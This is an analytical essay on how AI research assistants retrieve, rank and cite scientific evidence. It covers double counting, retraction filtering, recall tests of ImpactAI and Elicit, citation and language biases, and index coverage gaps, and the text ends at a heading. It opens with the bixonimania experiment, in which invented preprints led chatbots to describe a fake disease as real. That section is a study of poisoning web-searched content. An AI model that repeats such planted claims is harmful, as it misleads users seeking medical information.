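In 2024 the Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues invented an eye disease, bixonimania, to test whether chatbots would present it as real. Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates the first two blog posts about it to 15 March 2024 and two preprints to 26 April and 6 May. The preprints were easy to recognise as fakes. One, for instance, thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy", an institution from *Star Trek*.

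Chatbots were describing the disease to users within weeks of the preprints, according to Oddity Central's *Bixonimania*. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot among them. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the disease through web search, since new text usually takes longer to reach a model through training. People made the same mistake when a peer-reviewed medical journal cited the invented research as genuine, according to aicentral's *Bixonimania*.

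A search for an invented disease is an extreme case, because no genuine research exists to contradict the fake papers. On other questions, the error depends on the fakes' share of the papers in the same way that the error from missing studies depends on the missing share. Suppose genuine cash-transfer trials report an average effect of 0.20 and two invented ones report 0.60. The two fakes raise the average by 0.02 if there are 40 papers in total, but double it to 0.40 if there are only four.

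Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 246 papers retracted for paper-mill reasons in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023. These counts include only the papers that publishers caught. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), the researcher Anton Sokolov says that journals now retract about two in every thousand papers each year, and calls this a measure of "cleanup".

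To estimate how many paper-mill papers remain, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognise the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted ones and ran it on cancer research in PubMed from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of 2,647,471 papers (9.87%) and had an accuracy of 0.91, according to *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* (2026).

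Some flags are false alarms, so 9.87% is not the conservative lower bound on fraud that Scancar and colleagues take it to be. The accuracy figure alone isn't enough to work out how many flags are wrong. If the model wrongly flags 2% of genuine papers, it could have produced up to 53,000 false alarms, and at 9% it could have produced 238,000, nearly all the flags. Scancar and colleagues call flagging "a statistical screen, not an attribution of misconduct". Still, if only one flag in five were correct, about 2% of cancer papers would come from paper mills, roughly ten times the share of all papers that journals retract in a year.

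There is less evidence about papers that AI systems write. *The Universal Law of Academic Capital* cites an estimate from the Stockholm Declaration, a 2025 call to reform scientific publishing, that hundreds of thousands of fraudulent papers circulate each year, many of them from AI-powered paper factories. A screen trained on older paper-mill texts may not recognise the AI-written ones. But a paper written with AI is not necessarily fraudulent, since the researchers may have used a model to write up a real trial.

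### Counting the same evidence twice

A trial's results often appear in several documents, such as a preprint, a journal article, a follow-up article on the same participants and later reviews. A system that counts each document as a separate study gives that trial too much weight.

Suppose four equally large trials have measured the effect of cash transfers on girls' attendance. Three found 0.10 and one found 0.50, so the average is 0.20. The trial that found 0.50 appears in three papers: a preprint, the journal version and a later article about the same girls. A system that counts each paper as a separate trial has three results of 0.10 and three of 0.50, so its average is 0.30.

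In general, if trial *i* found an effect xᵢ and appears in mᵢ papers:

average over papers − average over trials = cov(m, x) / mean of m

Here cov(m, x), the covariance, is the average of the products mᵢxᵢ minus the product of the two averages. In the example it is 0.45 − 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, and dividing by 1.5 gives the error of 0.10. Duplicates therefore don't change the average if the number of papers per trial is unrelated to the results, but they cause a consistent error if researchers write more papers about successful trials.

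Even when the average is right, double counting makes it look too certain. If each trial has a standard error of 0.10, the average of four trials has a standard error of 0.10/√4 = 0.05. A system that counts one of the four trials three times, and treats the results as six independent trials, will calculate 0.10/√6, or about 0.04. The actual standard error of its average is about 0.058, because one trial has half the weight.

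The same applies to systems that combine confidence scores. Under the noisy-OR rule that Sun and Guo used, finding both a paper and its preprint could raise the confidence in a claim from 0.60 to 0.84, when it should stay at 0.60.

Reviews make double counting harder to see. If a search also returns three reviews that each pool the same four trials, an assistant might write that three reviews and six studies support cash transfers. A reader couldn't tell from that statement that all nine documents are based on four trials, only one of which found a large effect.

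### What deduplication and retraction checks catch

Removing records with the same DOI or title catches most exact copies, but it misses a preprint whose DOI and title both differ from those of the published version. It can also miss copies whose titles have small spelling differences. Thelwall and colleagues merged two lists of retracted papers by DOI and title, but duplicates remained, partly because hyphens and Greek letters appeared differently in the two lists.

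Neither method links two different articles about one trial. A system could link them by the trial's registration number, if both give it, or by matching the place, dates and number of participants. It should group such papers rather than delete all but one, because the second article may report exam results that the first left out. Grouping would also let a system apply a journal article's retraction to its preprint.

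Retraction data is now easy to obtain, and Retraction Watch's database is free. Tay recommends that providers load the database, exclude retracted papers by default, and look up the DOI of every uploaded PDF. MIT Technology Review reports that Consensus first cited 18 of the 21 retracted papers, then five after it began using retraction data from several sources.

How complete that data is depends on the measure. Gracia found that OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in October 2026, but the sample came from Retraction Watch's own list and so could not include retractions missing from it. Enago cites a study of 49,924 papers that at least one of four sources (Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science) listed as retracted. Only 3% were marked as retracted in all four, but a paper fails that test if even one source has no record of it at all. Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's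 cofounder, does not call its database comprehensive.

The flag must also reach the model that writes the answer. An experiment with European laws suggests how much this could help. Gracia gave five models an original passage and its official correction and asked them to choose the valid one. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, close to chance. When a label identified the correction and gave the dates, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time. The label made the task easy, however, and nobody has run the same test with retraction notices.

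Filtering out retracted papers leaves in the papers that relied on them. In Gracia's sample, 53% of retracted papers were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. Enago cites another study in which only 5.4% of later citations acknowledged the retraction. If a meta-analysis includes a fabricated trial, its pooled result stays wrong after the trial is retracted, and an AI system may quote that result even if its corpus contains no retracted papers.

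Many doubtful papers also have no retraction notice. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) examined research on RNA molecules that do not carry instructions for making proteins, a field that paper mills have targeted. It found many papers that journals had not retracted even though readers had posted concerns about them.

Some retracted papers still have sound results. Thelwall and colleagues point out that plagiarism, duplicate publication or an ethical violation need not make a finding false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and some notices gave more than one reason. Leaving out a duplicate loses no evidence if the original is in the corpus. Evidence is lost when the only report of a trial is left out because of a consent violation,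 though leaving it out may be right on ethical grounds.

### The cost of stricter filters

Since retraction checks miss so much, a provider might instead filter out papers that show signs of poor quality. Such filters can also remove a lot of sound work.

Using a language model to judge which papers to keep would be drastic. Thelwall asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Depending on the model and journal, the models answered yes for 58% to 100% of the articles for which they gave a usable answer. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found plausible problems in two. The share flagged depended more on the model than on the journal, so whether such a filter kept a paper would depend largely on which model the provider chose.

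Reference lists are a better signal but still a weak one. An analysis cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* found that journals had retracted 0.98% of articles that cited one retracted paper and 9.58% of those that cited five. Removing every article with five such citations would discard about nine unretracted papers for each retracted one, though some of the nine may have flaws that nobody has caught.

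Filtering by journal is easier to justify, because the non-coding RNA study found problem papers concentrated in a limited number of journals and publishers. But a provider that excludes a journal also excludes the work of its honest authors, and a small regional journal may be the only one that published the trials from its area. Ranking papers by journal reputation, as Consensus did in Tay's account, may have a similar effect, because it can push those trials below the cut-off.

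Excluding a whole journal to remove a fabricated trial can distort an average more than the fabricated trial does. Suppose 15 cash-transfer trials in well-known journals report an average effect of 0.20. A regional journal has published five more, of which four are sound and found no effect, and one is invented and reports 0.60. The 19 genuine trials average about 0.16. Keeping all 20 gives 0.18, while excluding the regional journal gives 0.20, which is further from 0.16. If the four sound regional trials had instead found 0.20, excluding the journal would have removed the error entirely. Removing only the invented trial gives the right average in both cases, but someone has to identify it first.

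## How search and ranking narrow the evidence

A sound, public paper in the corpus will still not reach the model that writes the answer if the search fails to match it to the question or the ranking places it below the cut-off. The World Bank's test of ImpactAI ran different searches on the same database, so it shows how much depends on the search method.

### Searching by catalogue and by meaning

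One of ImpactAI's two searches uses a catalogue in which each trial has labels for the programme it tested, the outcome it measured and the country. A language model translates the question into these labels, and the system returns every trial filed under them. A single label can cover "cash transfer", "unconditional grant" and "social assistance payment", so the search can find a trial whichever of these phrases its paper uses.

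Searching by the catalogue's labels fails when none of them matches the question. One user asked what helps households recover after natural disasters. The catalogue had labels for drought, climate change and conflict, but none for natural disasters. The system could drop natural disasters from the search and return trials about recovery in general, or search for "drought" instead and miss the trials on floods and earthquakes.

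The other search uses embeddings. It needs no label for "natural disasters" because the embeddings of texts about floods and earthquakes should be close to the embedding of that phrase. The system collects the results closest to the question, each covering one programme and one outcome. A language model then reads them all and rejects those that only sound similar.

To compare the catalogue and embedding searches, the World Bank listed the trials from 29 systematic reviews that were also in ImpactAI's database, which held 7,354 trials at the time. On average, the catalogue search found 45% of these trials and the embedding search found 85%. Using both raised the share to 88%. The embedding search took a median of 77 seconds per question, compared with 6 seconds for the catalogue search. The longer search is mostly worth the wait for a ministry, but perhaps not for someone who wants a quick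 explanation.

Adding the catalogue search helped less than it would have if the two searches had missed trials independently of each other. In that case, they would together have missed about 8% of trials (55% of 15%), but they missed 12%. Trials that are hard to find with one search therefore seem to be hard to find with the other, perhaps because their descriptions are vague. This calculation is rough because the World Bank's figures are averages over reviews.

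The test left out trials that the database lacked, so it measures how well the search works but not how complete the database is. If the database had held only 60% of the trials in the 29 reviews, the embedding search would still have scored 85%, but it would have found only 51% of all the trials in those reviews.

### What the cut-off removes

ImpactAI reached its 85% score by screening the 2,500 closest results. Screening only the closest 1,000 gave about 83%, so the other 1,500 added about two percentage points. The trials it missed either ranked below the top 2,500 or failed the language model's check.

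Even if each of those 2,500 results came from a different trial, they would cover only a third of the database. ImpactAI now holds more than twice as many trials as it did then, so the same cut-off may cover a smaller share of the relevant ones.

Most assistants read far less than this. The search in *AutoSynthesis*, the automated meta-analysis that recovered five of seven known studies, returned just 28 candidate records, of which 19 met the screening criteria. Later steps could not recover a study that the search had missed.

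*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a question-answering assistant with a much tighter cut-off, built for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs entirely on a phone because clinics there cannot count on an internet connection. It searches 87 guideline documents split into 63,650 passages, but the model that writes the answer receives only the three passages closest to the question. The limit is needed because the assistant can handle only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, including the question and the instructions.

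Ren tested the search with 3,185 clinical questions, using another language model to grade how useful each passage was. For about 70% of the questions, at least one of the top three passages had complete, specific information. The best of seven search methods, which needs an internet connection, reached 75%. So for at least a quarter of the questions, the model had to answer without such a passage.

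Some of those passages may not have existed. To check this, Ren pooled the top 20 passages from all seven methods for a different set of questions, 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya. The pool held a complete, specific passage for 89% of the cases. The two percentages come from different questions, so their difference is not the exact loss from the cut-off, but they suggest that a longer list would often have helped.

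Recall at a fixed cut-off is sometimes low because of how the test is designed. In *MetaSyn*, papers published after the original reviewers had finished searching took up some of the 100 places in the results list. Removing those papers and refilling the list improved the score. Someone asking the question today would want the newer papers, so counting them as errors makes the search look worse than it is.

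### Citation counts and publication dates

When there are more relevant papers than the cut-off allows, the ranking rule determines which ones the model reads. Many academic assistants rely on Semantic Scholar, whose search favors exact title matches, highly cited papers and recent papers. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) looked for signs of these preferences in Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that searches Semantic Scholar. They asked it ten questions about the study of science itself, such as how well the h-index measures a researcher's impact.

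Asta retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, reranks them, and keeps the 50 most relevant passages. In the first round of the audit, the ten reports cited an average of 26 papers each.

The preference for highly cited papers was limited. Of the 262 references in the first round, 56 had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. The median citation count ranged from 4 to 62 across reports. A search that matches passages to a question can evidently find rarely cited papers even if its ranking gives some weight to citation counts.

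Asta had cited about 2.1 million papers across all its users' questions, and 55% of them had appeared since 2020. Some of that share could be due to growth in the number of papers published each year and to users often asking about new topics. We would need to know what share of the relevant papers were that recent to tell how far the ranking favoured them.

Asta's design most clearly favors open-access papers, which anyone can read for free. Its keyword search covers about 108 million abstracts, but its passage search covers the full text of only about 12 million papers, all open access. In the audit, Asta retrieved an average of about 250 passages per question and only 11 abstracts. A paywalled trial of cash transfers could therefore appear only as one of those few abstracts, while an open-access trial could appear through any passage that matched the question.

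### The wording of the question

People who need evidence often use different words from the people who write it. A midwife might ask about "severe nausea" when the guideline uses "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe, persistent vomiting in pregnancy. As with "stipends" and "cash transfers", an embedding search can connect the two phrases where a keyword search cannot, but only if its embedding model has learned that they are related.

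The Zanzibar assistant's results varied with the kind of question, even though the search method and corpus stayed the same. For Ren's 3,185 clinical questions, 78% of the top three passages contained something useful, compared with only 40% for the Kenyan nurses' cases. The gap is probably not due to wording alone, because the nurses' cases include general problems such as burns, which guidelines on pregnancy and birth cover in little depth.

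Ren also trained two rerankers on graded examples. On the test questions, they raised the share of useful passages from 49% to between 72% and 79%. On the Kenyan cases, the share stayed between 24% and 28%, about the same as without the rerankers. A provider that tunes its ranking on tidy questions may therefore report a large improvement that its users don't get.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested 100 questions and found no consistent improvement from having a language model rewrite them in the literature's own terms. In the same study, an AI agent that could look only for exact strings of text found 8% of the target papers during its search, compared with 46% for an agent with ordinary search tools. Even the agent with ordinary tools did no better than a single embedding search.

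The targets in that test were papers that had inspired later research, and such papers may share neither wording nor subject with the question. Finding trials of a named treatment should be easier. The agents also ran on older models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so that the models would not have seen the answers in training. Agents built on stronger models found more, but only about as much as the embedding search.

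Kudelka audited four AI tools and found a clearer benefit from rewording plain questions as Boolean queries. Plain questions often returned fewer than the 20 records requested. Boolean queries completed more searches and returned a larger share of records that readers could trace and check.

### How much of a completed review Elicit finds

Tests of Elicit, one of the most widely used academic assistants, have produced very different recall figures. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) describe how, in early 2025, they compared Elicit with four completed reviews by turning each review's question into a query. Elicit retrieved the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, scored them against the review's criteria, and accepted those above a threshold.

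Lau and Golder recorded what happened to each publication that the human reviewers had included, so readers can see where Elicit lost them.

| Review topic | Included by the reviewers | In Semantic Scholar | In Elicit's top 500 | Accepted by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 51 | 25 | 14 |
| Cost-effectiveness of exercise programmes | 50 | 45 | 23 | 12 |
| Drugs to widen blood vessels in fertility treatment | 48 | 43 | 36 | 32 |
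| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 41 | 20 | 12 |
| All four | 195 | 180 | 104 | 70 |

Elicit missed 76 publications because of its search and the search's cut-off, far more than the 34 it missed in screening or the 15 it missed because of gaps in its index. A library login would have done little to recover the 76, because 51 of them were open access.

Results were best for the drug question, with 75% of the publications in the top 500, compared with 45% to 49% for the other three questions. Treatments other than drugs were also harder to find in human searches. Lau and Golder suggest that a drug review's criteria are clearer and easier to apply.

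Elicit's screening was also erratic. It accepted nine papers for the exercise review that the criteria excluded because they were published before 2015. It treated two copies of one paper as different studies and scored them 4.1 and 4.8, so one copy failed and the other passed. For breast reconstruction, it rejected an eligible study that scored 4.8 but accepted others with the same score.

But Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the human reviewers had missed. Four were trials of fertility treatment that neither MEDLINE nor Embase had indexed. Counting these 11, Lau and Golder put average recall at 39.5% for Elicit and 94.5% for the original searches. Elicit's precision was 42%, against about 8% for the original searches, so a reader would waste less time on irrelevant papers.

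*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a later test by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, reported far better results in November 2026. Its search had an average recall of 95.0% across 888 Cochrane reviews, and recall was 100% for most of them. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and the other four for the drug company Pfizer. Elicit advertises the same 95% for its product, and in May 2026 it reported that figure for a set of 994 Cochrane reviews.

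Differences between the tests help explain the gap. The 95% describes the search alone, before any screening. Lau and Golder's comparable figure is the share that reached the top 500, which was 53% overall and 63% for the two Cochrane reviews. Elicit's search has also changed since then and can now gather up to 40,000 papers for a review, although Tang and colleagues give no cut-off for their test in their summary.

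The newer test was also easier in some respects. Tang and colleagues used each review's title as the query, and a Cochrane title such as "Vasodilators for women undergoing fertility treatment" names the drugs and the patients precisely, which ordinary users' questions rarely do. The team counted only studies with a DOI, which are probably easier to find than those without one. Their reviews averaged about eight of these studies, whereas Lau and Golder's averaged 49 publications, and eight studies fit above a cut-off more easily than 49.

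Screening would add little to the loss, based on Tang and colleagues' figures. It kept 96.9% of the relevant papers at the abstract stage and 99.5% at the full-text stage. If these two rates and the search rate held for the same set of papers, about 92% would survive from search to final selection, compared with 36% in Lau and Golder's test.

Elicit has probably improved a great deal, but nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from changes in the product rather than from differences between the tests. Running the current version on Lau and Golder's four questions would help separate the two. Until someone does, 95% is a reasonable expectation for a precisely worded question about a medical treatment, but optimistic for a broad public health question.

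### Different papers from one run to the next

Someone who asks an AI system the same question twice may get an answer based on different papers. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta their ten questions on 29 October and again on 2 November, using the same settings and computer. For one question, 21 of the 22 papers cited in the first report appeared again in the second. For another, on whether open-access papers attract more citations, only 13 of 38 did.

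The corpus is unlikely to have changed enough in four days to explain this. Asta also retrieved nearly the same number of passages each time. The variation probably came from steps that use a language model, such as rewriting the question or selecting quotations. Asta assigned four of the ten questions to a different field of study in the second run, which may have redirected the search. But the references also changed for questions whose field stayed the same.

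In half of the first-round reports, Asta cited more papers than it had listed as relevant during the search. One reason may be that when it quotes a passage, it can also cite the papers mentioned there. Well-known papers are mentioned in more passages, so they are more likely to be added this way.

The overlap between two runs gives a rough idea of how much each one missed. The two reports on open access cited 38 and 29 papers, with 13 in common, so neither contained more than about 70% of the 54 different papers cited. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If each run had drawn papers independently from a single pool, the pool would hold about 38 × 29 / 13, or 85 papers. The true number is probably higher, because papers that rank well were more likely to appear in both runs, which made the overlap larger than chance would.

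This instability does not by itself bias an answer. If the choice among equally relevant papers is close to random, each report draws on a small sample of them, and combining several runs would give a better sample. The audit compared references, not conclusions, so the two reports on open access may well have reached the same view. But combining runs does not correct a preference present in every run, so if each search favours famous trials, the combined sample will too.

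In Kudelka's audit of 16 runs, results still changed between repeated runs after the switch from plain questions to Boolean queries. A fixed keyword query sent directly to a database is more dependable. Elicit describes its semantic search as "less transparent and reproducible" than keyword search and now offers both, so that reviewers can report a search that others can repeat.

### Papers that models name from memory

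A language model favors certain papers when it searches, because its training covered some papers and not others. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) measured this bias by asking ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, without letting them search. Naser then looked up each reference in three databases and examined the real ones.

| | Papers the models named | Comparison |
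|---|---|---|
| Median citations, by model | 359 to 1,133 | 50 to 100 for the four fields |
| Share open access, by model | 77% to 92% | 50% to 55% of all literature |

Naser attributes both patterns to training data, in which famous and freely available papers appear most often. The two most accurate models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, named the most highly cited papers and the largest share of open-access ones.

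The citation figures overstate the preference for highly cited papers, because the prompts asked for references that were either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational". Dropping invented references probably widened the gap further, since a model is more likely to get the details right for a paper that appeared often in its training data. Neither problem explains the open-access result as easily, because the prompts didn't ask for open-access papers.

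Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made a fairer comparison. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers from language processing conferences. Six models, working without search, saw the surrounding text and suggested papers to fill each gap. The team then compared these suggestions with the papers the human authors had cited. All 1,746 papers came out after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

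The papers the models chose had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the humans chose. The gap was widest for papers cited in support of a claim. It was much smaller for papers cited for disagreement or for contrast with another approach, and two models chose papers with fewer citations than the humans did. In these cases, however, the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices.

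Algaba and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2025. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of that study, the references that models recommend broadly follow human citation habits but lean further toward highly cited papers and papers by small teams.

People favor their own and their collaborators' work more than the models do. In the conference papers, human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of cases where the team could trace the connection, while the models did so in no more than 1.6%. That is an advantage for a reader who wants evidence from outside one research group.

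### How far these preferences carry over to search

Results from models without search apply only partly to systems that use it, because a model can cite papers that a search returns even if it learned nothing about them in training. Naser's medians were 359 or more, while Asta's were 4 to 62, which suggests that retrieval removes much of the preference for famous papers. The subjects and questions differ, so the comparison cannot show how much.

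The preference for older papers may reverse. Naser found that all ten models invented more references when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, presumably because recent papers are rarer in their training data. Search engines, by contrast, often favour recent papers. An agent that can search may therefore take its older references mostly from the model's memory and its newer ones from the search.

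But the model still writes the queries, decides which results to read, and picks the papers to cite. Liu and colleagues tested whether live web search would correct another of the models' habits, that of rarely citing a paper to disagree with it. They chose about 600 gaps in which a third of the human citations were critical. GPT-5.1's citations were critical 10.9% of the time without search and 10.2% with it.

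Search therefore did not correct this habit. If the habit carries over to questions about evidence, an assistant might find a trial that contradicts the others and mention it only as background. The test did not show this directly, because the team classified the sentences the model wrote and not the findings of the papers it cited. The team also did not measure whether search reduced the preference for highly cited papers, and it tested search with only one model.

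### Whether citation counts indicate quality

Search providers can reasonably defend ranking by citations. Researchers are more likely to build on a large, careful trial than on a small, careless one, so highly cited papers may be better on average than obscure ones. They have also had more readers who might have noticed a mistake. When a reader needs only one sound source to explain an idea, a well-known paper is usually a safe choice.

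Citations also depend on factors such as a paper's age, its field and its journal's reputation. Some retracted papers have many citations. Citations depend on a paper's results as well, and this matters more than the other factors when the question is about effects. Among the antidepressant trials, positive ones had about 2.9 times as many citations as negative ones.

A ratio of that size can noticeably change an average. Suppose 40 equally large and equally careful trials have tested a cash transfer. Half found an effect of 0.40 and half found none, so the true average is 0.20. Suppose also that successful trials typically get 2.9 times as many citations, and that within each group a trial's citations typically vary by a factor of three in either direction. (In statistical terms, the logarithm of the citation count is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of ln 3.)

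| Trials the assistant keeps | Share that found an effect | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 50% | 0.20 |
| The 20 most cited | About 68% | About 0.27 |
| The 5 most cited | About 84% | About 0.34 |

The error grows as the cut-off tightens, because the most cited trials are the most one-sided group. Ranking by citations pushes the estimate upward every time. An estimate from five randomly chosen trials would also be unreliable, with a typical error of about 0.08, but it would be as likely to fall below 0.20 as above it.

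The example assumes that citation counts are unrelated to quality, which is the least favourable case for ranking by them. If the successful trials were also better designed, some of the shift would be a correction. Even then, a provider would do better to rank trials by their design, because papers usually report the number of participants and the method of randomization, and neither depends on whether the treatment worked.

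A system can also avoid choosing among relevant studies. ImpactAI puts every result that passes the language model's check into the answer, so an uncited trial has the same chance of being included as a famous one, provided it is among the 2,500 results the model reads.

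## Less-studied subjects, regions and languages

For many questions, a search has few relevant papers to rank. Few researchers have studied the subject or the place, and the corpus may lack the journals in which they published. One argument holds that AI systems give their worst answers to these questions. It has four premises:

1. Researchers have done fewer studies on these subjects and places.
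2. Indexes hold a smaller share of those studies, and fewer of them are in English.
3. Search models know the vocabulary of those studies less well, so they rank them lower or miss them.
4. The system fills the gap with findings from elsewhere, often without telling the reader.

Researchers have measured the gaps in the indexes well, and in a few fields they have counted the existing studies. The claims about vocabulary and borrowed findings are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

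### How much research exists, and how much the indexes hold

Even within one field, some subjects have far fewer studies than others. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than 100 clinical trials have tested digital treatments for depression. About a dozen have tested them for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance.

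Some languages are also studied less than others. In *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025) searched for papers from 2005 to 2025 on machine translation, speech recognition and other language technology for African languages. They found 1,902 papers covering 517 languages, an average of fewer than four per language, though many papers cover several.

The index an AI system uses strongly affects how many of the existing studies it can search. *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* (Khanna, Ball and colleagues, 2022) studied 25,671 journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program. About 80% are in the Global South, the poorer countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The table also includes figures from ISSN's *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) for open-access titles. The OpenAlex share in the first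 row comes from *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024), which cites the same study of Open Journal Systems.

| Journals counted | Number | In OpenAlex | In Scopus | In Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals using Open Journal Systems | 25,671 | 64% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Open-access titles in the ISSN directory | 62,701 | 55% | 12% | 10% |

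OpenAlex also lists nearly three-quarters of the 19,414 university-run journals counted in *University journals in the global academic publishing landscape*. These figures are for journals, and an index can list a journal but still lack many of its articles.

Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck counted articles in journals based in Africa. For 1996 to 2022, OpenAlex had 1,055,096 of them, Scopus 392,625 and Web of Science 357,879. They also checked OpenAlex against African Journals Online, a platform that hosts more than 700 journals from 39 countries. OpenAlex had 98% of the platform's articles that could be matched by DOI, but this comparison left out the 54% of the platform's articles that have no DOI.

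The records that only OpenAlex holds are also less complete. The next table covers African articles with a DOI in OpenAlex's November 2023 release.

| | Also in Scopus or Web of Science | Only in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 306,216 | 584,977 |
| With an abstract | 93% | 62% |
| With references | 85% | 31% |
| With authors' affiliations | 84% | 55% |

A tool that drops records without abstracts would lose about 245,000 of these articles, and 92% of those lost are in neither Scopus nor Web of Science. An agent that follows reference lists would also find fewer leads in this group. Articles from African journals may therefore be hard to find even in a corpus that includes those journals.

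Coverage can also get worse over time. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) compared the index with Web of Science for 12 countries. China was the only country for which OpenAlex had more papers than Web of Science in the early years but fewer from 2016 to 2020.

### How much of the literature is in English

*Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the languages of articles published from 2000 to 2020. Fourteen people also checked the language of the full text, where they could find it, for a sample of 6,836 OpenAlex articles. The Scopus and Dimensions figures below come from *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources* (2020).

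| Index | Share in English |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 96% |
| Scopus | 90% |
| Dimensions | 86% |
| OpenAlex, according to its own labels | 75% |
| OpenAlex, corrected after the manual check | 68% |

OpenAlex overstates the share of its articles that are in English. Software guesses each article's language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract, and many articles in other languages have an English title and abstract. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones as English.

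When OpenAlex mislabels a Russian article as English, an English query can still match its English abstract, and a filter for English papers won't remove it. But a filter for Russian papers would return only about a third of the Russian articles in OpenAlex, which holds almost three times as many as its labels indicate.

The gap may matter little for science as a whole. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) puts the share of academic publishing in English at 80% to 95%, depending on the field, and rising. The share in OpenAlex is lower, at 68%, possibly because OpenAlex defines "article" broadly. About 19% of the documents in the manual check were not research articles.

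A worldwide average is a poor guide to research on one region, though. In SciELO and Redalyc, two large libraries of mainly Latin American journals, 43.7% of articles from 1995 to 2018 were in Spanish, 32.1% in Portuguese and 23.9% in English, according to a study cited in *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* (2025). A system that read only English could miss about three-quarters of that literature.

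Latin America also shows that regional gaps can be narrowed. OpenAlex labels more than 90% of its Spanish and Portuguese articles correctly. Céspedes and colleagues suggest this is because the region's open libraries and repositories supply good records even for little-known journals.

### Whether search models know the vocabulary

Some Mexican programmes pay pupils grants, called *becas* in Spanish. An embedding model whose training texts rarely discuss Mexican schools may not place that word close to "cash transfers". The same could happen with the name of a local programme or a little-studied disease.

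Belay and colleagues' search gives some indirect evidence that language models can miss papers on less-studied languages. They had two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, screen 36,494 titles and abstracts for work on African language technology. Gemini picked 2,281 papers, and people confirmed 1,902 of them as relevant. GPT-4.1-mini picked only 1,569 of those 2,281, so it missed at least 333 of the confirmed papers, or 18%. But most of the disagreements concerned papers on Arabic, from countries such as Morocco and Egypt. The models may have interpreted those papers correctly but differed on whether to count them as African.

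Language models also make more errors on facts about poorer regions. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025) report in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* that a 2024 study of 20 models found an error rate on facts about countries 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. That study tested the models' recall, whereas a search depends on whether the model matches a question to a text it is given.

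A direct test would take papers with abstracts in both English and Spanish, index each version separately, and compare where the two versions rank for the same question. A similar test could replace a programme's local name with a standard term. These tests would separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of missing records.

### Deep-research reports on Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya

In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) tested whether deep-research tools could review a little-studied literature. They chose published surveys of language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, and wrote a prompt based on the questions those surveys addressed. They gave it to OpenAI's and Google's tools, changing only the country. The three researchers then scored the reports from 0 to 5 on a list of questions, using the surveys as a reference.

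Both tools scored below average at identifying the more valuable research, and Google's tool did worse on country-specific research. They often relied on surveys and summaries instead of the original papers, and their sources included Facebook and Reddit. An ordinary Google search found better and more recent papers across a wider range of subjects. Azime and colleagues found little misinformation in the reports, so false statements would rarely have alerted a reader that important work was missing.

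The test was small, and the people who designed it also did the scoring. Tonja was also the lead author of the Ethiopian survey and might naturally value the papers it included. The surveys are incomplete too, so a tool could have found good papers that a survey had missed. According to Belay and colleagues, the Ethiopian and Kenyan surveys each covered fewer than 50 papers, while the Nigerian one covered 329.

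The main limitation is that Azime and colleagues did not run the same test on a well-studied language. If the tools also overlook valuable papers on German or Japanese, their low scores reflect a general weakness in reviewing literature. The tools date from early 2025, and both companies have since released much stronger models.

### The UK-funded pilot

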